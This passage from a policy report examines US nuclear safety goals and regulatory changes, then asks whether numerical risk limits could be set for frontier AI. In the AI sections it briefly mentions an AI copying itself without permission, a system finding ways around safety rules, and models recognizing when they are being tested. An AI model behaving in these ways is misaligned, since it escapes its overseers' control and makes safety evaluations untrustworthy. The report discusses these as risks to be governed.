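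Defenders and critics of PRA disagree about how much this proves. Defenders argue that the historical average overstates the current risk, because Chernobyl's design was very different from that of US reactors and owners improved their plants after each accident. Critics reply that some past accidents had causes that analysts had missed or underestimated, such as the size of the Fukushima tsunami, and that the next accident may also have a cause that nobody has modeled. The two sides also disagree about whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three. Counting it as three treats the meltdowns as independent events, although one tsunami caused them all.

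There have been too few accidents to settle the question. If every reactor had a CDF of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in three, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. The record is much harder to reconcile with a CDF of 1 in 100,000, the industry's target for new designs, because the chance would then be about 1 in 900. This shows that past reactors were not that safe on average, though new designs may still meet the target.

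### Is the limit too strict?

Other critics believe that the NRC demands more safety from nuclear power than regulators demand elsewhere. For comparison, in a 1989 rule on benzene, an air pollutant that causes cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. It also aimed to keep the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

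The NRC's cancer limit of 2 in a million per year adds up to 1.4 in 10,000 over a 70-year life. This is slightly looser than the EPA's upper figure and 140 times looser than its lower one. The EPA also counts nonfatal cancers and applies its figures to the most exposed person, while the NRC counts only deaths and averages the risk over everyone within ten miles. By this comparison, the cancer limit is not unusually strict.

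The comparison with coal supports the critics better. The ACRS had estimated that a coal plant with a similar output causes 10 to 200 deaths a year. A nuclear plant at the cancer limit, with 100,000 people living within ten miles, would cause 0.2 deaths a year in that area. Even allowing for deaths farther away, the QHOs appear to be much stricter than the societal goal, which requires only that nuclear power be about as safe as its competitors.

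Critics also object to the work needed to show compliance. One commenter on the NRC's newest licensing rule wanted to exempt reactors from the QHOs if no postulated accident would expose a person at the site boundary to 1 rem. Another argued that the NRC's risk standards should match those that Congress set for air pollutants in the Clean Air Act. The NRC answered that the Act does not change its authority to set safety standards.

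### Part 53

The 1986 statement was still unchanged in August 2025, but the NRC's licensing rules are changing. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to develop a framework for licensing advanced reactors of any technology using risk estimates. That framework, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, as an optional alternative to the older licensing rules.

In 2020 the commissioners described their policy on the safety goals as an acceptable minimum standard for new reactors. An early draft of Part 53 put the QHOs in the rule, but commenters recalled that the commissioners rejected this in March 2024. Under the final rule, applicants propose their own "comprehensive risk metric," a measure of the plant's total risk, and an objective for that metric. The QHOs are one acceptable choice, but applicants do not have to use them or the two safety goals behind them.

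The NRC gave two main reasons. It wanted flexibility for designs that the usual measures do not fit. Core damage, for example, may have no meaningful definition in a molten salt reactor. It also wanted to avoid suggesting that one number could determine whether a plant was "safe enough," since adequate protection depends on the regulations as a whole.

The first reason is convincing for CDF and LERF but not for the QHOs, which measure deaths and can apply to any reactor. The second reason justifies having other tests besides the QHOs, but it doesn't justify making the QHOs optional, because the NRC could have required every applicant to meet them along with all the other rules.

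One commenter on the new approach wanted the QHOs in the rule, arguing that human health should come before efficiency. Another warned that vague requirements would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to move the risk metric from the rule to guidance. The NRC refused because it considered the metric a foundation of the framework.

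Others expected applicants to use the QHOs anyway, because developing an alternative and getting it approved could take years. The NRC disagreed and promised more guidance, but it conceded that similar efforts had been slow and expensive. Early applicants will probably find it easiest to use the QHOs. The rule matters more to developers whose designs would have difficulty meeting them, because those developers can now argue for another standard.

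### The 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations (Executive Order 14300). On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed two large changes, one to radiation protection and the other to reactor licensing.

The first would abolish the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," a principle the Commission already removed from the safety goals in 1983. Dose limits would stay the same. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The agency argues that the principle adds costs without a measurable gain in safety, and it expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down.

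The concern is that doses could rise toward the limits. The proposal itself gives grounds for this concern, because the NRC still considers the linear no-threshold model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. Under that model, every additional dose adds some cancer risk, even below the limits. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the change was still pending in late August.

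The licensing proposal covers everything from construction to emergency planning, and the NRC estimates that it would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion. The summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no change to the safety goals, but it does include new thresholds for sorting possible accidents, so that safety reviews concentrate on "credible, realistic risks," as the executive order requires. Supporters can argue that this directs effort where it does the most good. The danger is that reviewers would look less closely at the rarest accidents, whose frequency analysts know least about.

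This package was not yet final on October 22, when the NRC announced a narrower rule on the use of government test data. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the ACRS, the committee that first drafted the numerical goals. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change.

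The proposed siting rule is the part of the licensing proposal that bears most directly on the safety goals. The NRC would still prefer sparsely populated areas but would allow a reactor in a denser one if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. Small reactors could then be built near the cities and factories that need their power. The change would also weaken one of the NRC's best answers to Bernthal's objection, because the QHOs don't measure how much more harm an accident would do in a crowded area. The agency has yet to write guidance on how to make that comparison.

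## Can a target of this kind be set for frontier AI?

Nobody can yet set a target like this for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in a form that a regulator could check. Researchers who write about frontier AI have borrowed risk assessment methods and accident frequencies from nuclear regulation, but not the 0.1 percent rule. Companies and lawmakers mostly describe dangerous abilities without setting a limit on the probability of harm. Estimating the risk is much harder than choosing a number to compare it with. A limit on each person's risk would also do little to prevent the largest disasters.

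### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early and detailed proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as being able to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers safety measures. A company that releases a system already accepts some risk of harm, usually without saying how much.

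In most industries, companies estimate the risk of an activity and compare it directly with a threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulators as an exception, because they use thresholds indirectly, to choose safety measures, and propose doing the same for AI. A regulator or company would first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then model how an AI ability could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold. In nuclear terms, the risk threshold corresponds to a QHO and the capability threshold to a surrogate such as CDF.

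The paper's comparison with nuclear regulation is loose. The NRC mainly uses its benchmarks to screen additions to rules that already provide adequate protection, whereas the paper describes nuclear regulators as using risk thresholds to "determine adequate safety measures." AI has no comparable licensing rules, so a risk threshold would have to play a larger role in ensuring safety than it does for reactors. The paper also cites the 1983 trial version of the safety goals, with its 50-mile zone, rather than the 1986 statement.

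The argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm directly, while a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would reveal whether a company was tolerating far more risk from one than from the other. If the limit is fixed in advance, the company can't decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Companies would also stay free to find better safeguards as the technology changes.

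Koessler and colleagues give four arguments against:

- **Unreliable estimates.** There have been few incidents to learn from. Developers know what their systems can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers.
- **Too many uses.** A general-purpose technology has countless effects, so a regulator has to decide which harms count. It might include attacks but exclude job losses, for example.
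- **Bad incentives.** A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release.
- **Value judgments.** Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, including how to count future generations.

The paper concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. The NRC took a similar position in 1986, when it refused to make the safety goals the sole basis for licensing. The incentive problem is worse for AI, however. NRC staff can check a plant owner's figures against records of how often pumps and valves fail, but an AI developer's estimate would rest largely on judgment.

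### Other borrowings from nuclear regulation

Several later works draw on PRA but don't adopt a risk limit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into broad bands of likelihood and severity, because there is too little data on AI accidents to estimate precise frequencies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the three levels of nuclear PRA and outlines a system in which developers estimate the harm from a model and regulators compare it with a limit policymakers have set beforehand. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes inspiration from the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* but describes classical PRA as a poor fit for AI without major changes.

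Others use nuclear power only as a comparison. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite British limits via the 2024 paper. In the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They contrast these figures with AI companies' capability thresholds but don't propose an equivalent. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* mentions that nuclear safety regulation started with narrow, practical steps. It suggests a threshold for AI based on computing power.

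Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a numerical target. He reasoned in an interview for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* (Koch) gives his meltdown figure as 1 in a million instead. Both meltdown figures are lower than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000. Russell's step from meltdown to extinction is also a matter of intuition. His limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times lower than the one for a meltdown, even though a meltdown may kill nobody.

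Russell added that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Combined with the proposed limits, that implies an extinction risk of about 0.1 percent a year. The same interview quotes AI executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, but without a time period, so their estimates can't be compared directly with a yearly limit.

In January 2026, Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level of extinction risk was presumably zero, and that "safe" is hard to define for a technology with so many uses. Russell proposed red lines for behavior instead. For example, an AI system should never copy itself without permission or advise terrorists on biological weapons. Regulators could enforce such rules without estimating the chance of extinction, but they would not know how much risk remained even if every system complied.

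### What companies and laws require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities or by estimated risk, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the policies describe dangerous abilities and use tests to determine whether a model has them. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found the thresholds largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They give the example of "meaningful uplift" in creating a biological weapon, which does not specify how much help is too much.

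Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can move. If each company compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, every release may seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

None of the numbers in these laws limits the probability of harm. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 computing operations in training to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Its code of practice asks developers to model and estimate those risks with "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. California's SB 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safeguards, but does not limit how likely such a disaster may be. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks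 and incident reports. The QHOs, by contrast, limit each person's chance of death, regardless of how many people die at once.

President Trump announced a voluntary agreement with technology companies on September 29, 2026. According to *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026), a critical commentary, the agreement commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards, but provides no effective means of enforcement. A company could follow all of these procedures without stating how much risk it accepts.

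### From ability to harm

CDF works as a surrogate because analysts can estimate the chance of death given core damage. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a similar chain for AI misuse:

*Chance of harm = chance that the ability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm*

A capability threshold covers only the first term. It is more like the amount of radioactive material in a reactor than like CDF, because that amount determines how much harm is possible but not how often an accident happens. Touzet and colleagues therefore call capability scores an input to a risk estimate rather than its result.

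Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone tries to use it for a mass killing, and 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds. These invented figures give a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. A regulator with a limit of 1 in a million could not tell whether the model met it.

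Researchers are trying to estimate the missing terms. In one study, Malcolm Murray of the research organization SaferAI showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. A related method starts with historical data on attacks and estimates how much AI increases the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. This method produces a range for expected damage per year, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

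The method has a weakness familiar from reactor risk analysis. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the inputs in any pair might be related. For example, one improvement in an AI model's abilities could make several steps of an attack easier at once. Tests of ability also become less informative once AI models score near the maximum or can recognize that they are being tested.

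AI also changes faster than reactors do. A developer may replace a model within months, and new tools can change what a model can do after its release. Regulators would face the same problem as the NRC does with an unfamiliar reactor design, for which the usual surrogates for risk may not be valid.

Without agreed estimates, whether AI meets a risk limit depends more on which expert is consulted than on where the limit is set. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent a year, or 20,000 times the NRC's prompt-death limit of 5 in 10 million. Franzen is much less worried about extinction. Changing the limit tenfold would not settle a disagreement of that size.

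### Deliberate misuse

The NRC's safety goals leave out sabotage. An AI limit that similarly left out deliberate attacks would miss many of the cases that prompted the proposals, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The frequency of an attack is hard to estimate because attackers, unlike pumps, adapt to defenses. A criminal who is blocked by one safeguard may try another. Touzet and colleagues note that models built on past cyberattacks quickly become obsolete as a result, and that many victims don't share data about breaches. Loss of control over an AI system raises a similar problem, because the system itself may find ways around safety rules.

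These difficulties are more severe for some kinds of harm than for others. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data, and insurers already want their cost expressed in money. Successful biological attacks that kill many people are so rare that past cases provide little evidence of their frequency. In *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell suggests to NDTV that governments set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. This would let them begin with limits on the harms they can measure best.

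### Who is nearby?

The QHOs apply to people within one mile or ten miles of a reactor. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the zone for AI may have to be the whole world, since companies offer their systems globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected computer.

Averaging over the world would make the limit very weak, because it dilutes local risks far more than the 50-mile cancer zone that the NRC rejected. If AI-assisted attacks killed 4,000 people in the same city every year, the average person's annual risk would still be just under 5 in 10 million. Limits for particular countries or groups would avoid this problem, but analysts would have to predict where attackers would strike.

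Someone must also decide whether the limit applies to each AI model or to all of them together, since risks add up across models as they do across reactors at one site. If ten AI models each exposed everyone on Earth to an added risk of 5 in 10 million, each person's total added risk would be 5 in a million. A limit on each model would therefore have to come with a limit on all models combined, and a way to divide that combined limit among competing companies.

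### An illustration with 8.2 billion people

Suppose a government applied the prompt-death limit of 5 in 10 million per year to AI, counting all 8.2 billion people in the world. The limit would allow about 4,100 expected deaths a year, but it would not restrict how those deaths are distributed over time.

A yearly chance of 5 in 10 million that everyone dies would meet the limit exactly. So would a yearly chance of about 0.4 percent that an event kills one million people chosen at random. A given person would have a 1 in 8,200 chance of being among the victims, and 0.4 percent divided by 8,200 is again about 5 in 10 million. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 19 percent. Few people would call that acceptable, even though each person's individual risk would be within the limit.

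Bernthal's objection about a reactor in Central Park applies to AI on a global scale. A limit on individual risk works reasonably well for a remote plant because few people live close enough for an accident to kill them quickly. With AI, a single event could kill people everywhere.

Averages are still useful. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) argues that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives on average, which is a good reason to work on the problem. But the same calculation treats 4,100 separate deaths every year as equal to a tiny chance of losing everyone, including the generations that would have followed.

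A societal risk limit would restrict how often events of a given size may happen. The table applies the ACRS's 1980 weighting for large accidents, an exponent of 1.2, to the AI example and keeps the weighted total at 4,100 a year.

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly chance under the individual limit | Highest yearly chance with the ACRS weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 4,100 | Certain | 1 in 5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 240 | 1 in 3,900 |
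| 100 million | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 970,000 |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 190 million |

The weighting cuts the chance of a million-death event over 50 years from 19 percent to just over 1 percent. It also puts the limit for extinction within the range that Russell proposed, although he arrived at it differently.

The result depends heavily on the weighting. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but makes the limit 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths. An accident with 1,000 deaths may therefore happen no more than once in a billion years. If the rule were extended to a million deaths, far beyond its purpose, it would allow a chance of 1 in a quadrillion per year, which no risk assessment could verify.

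Touzet and colleagues argue that the worst outcomes must have zero probability and that developers should have to prove it. They point to the design basis accidents that every nuclear plant must withstand. But nuclear engineers know what each part of a reactor does and can list the accidents to test against. AI developers train their systems on data rather than assembling them from parts they understand, and cannot yet offer a comparable proof.
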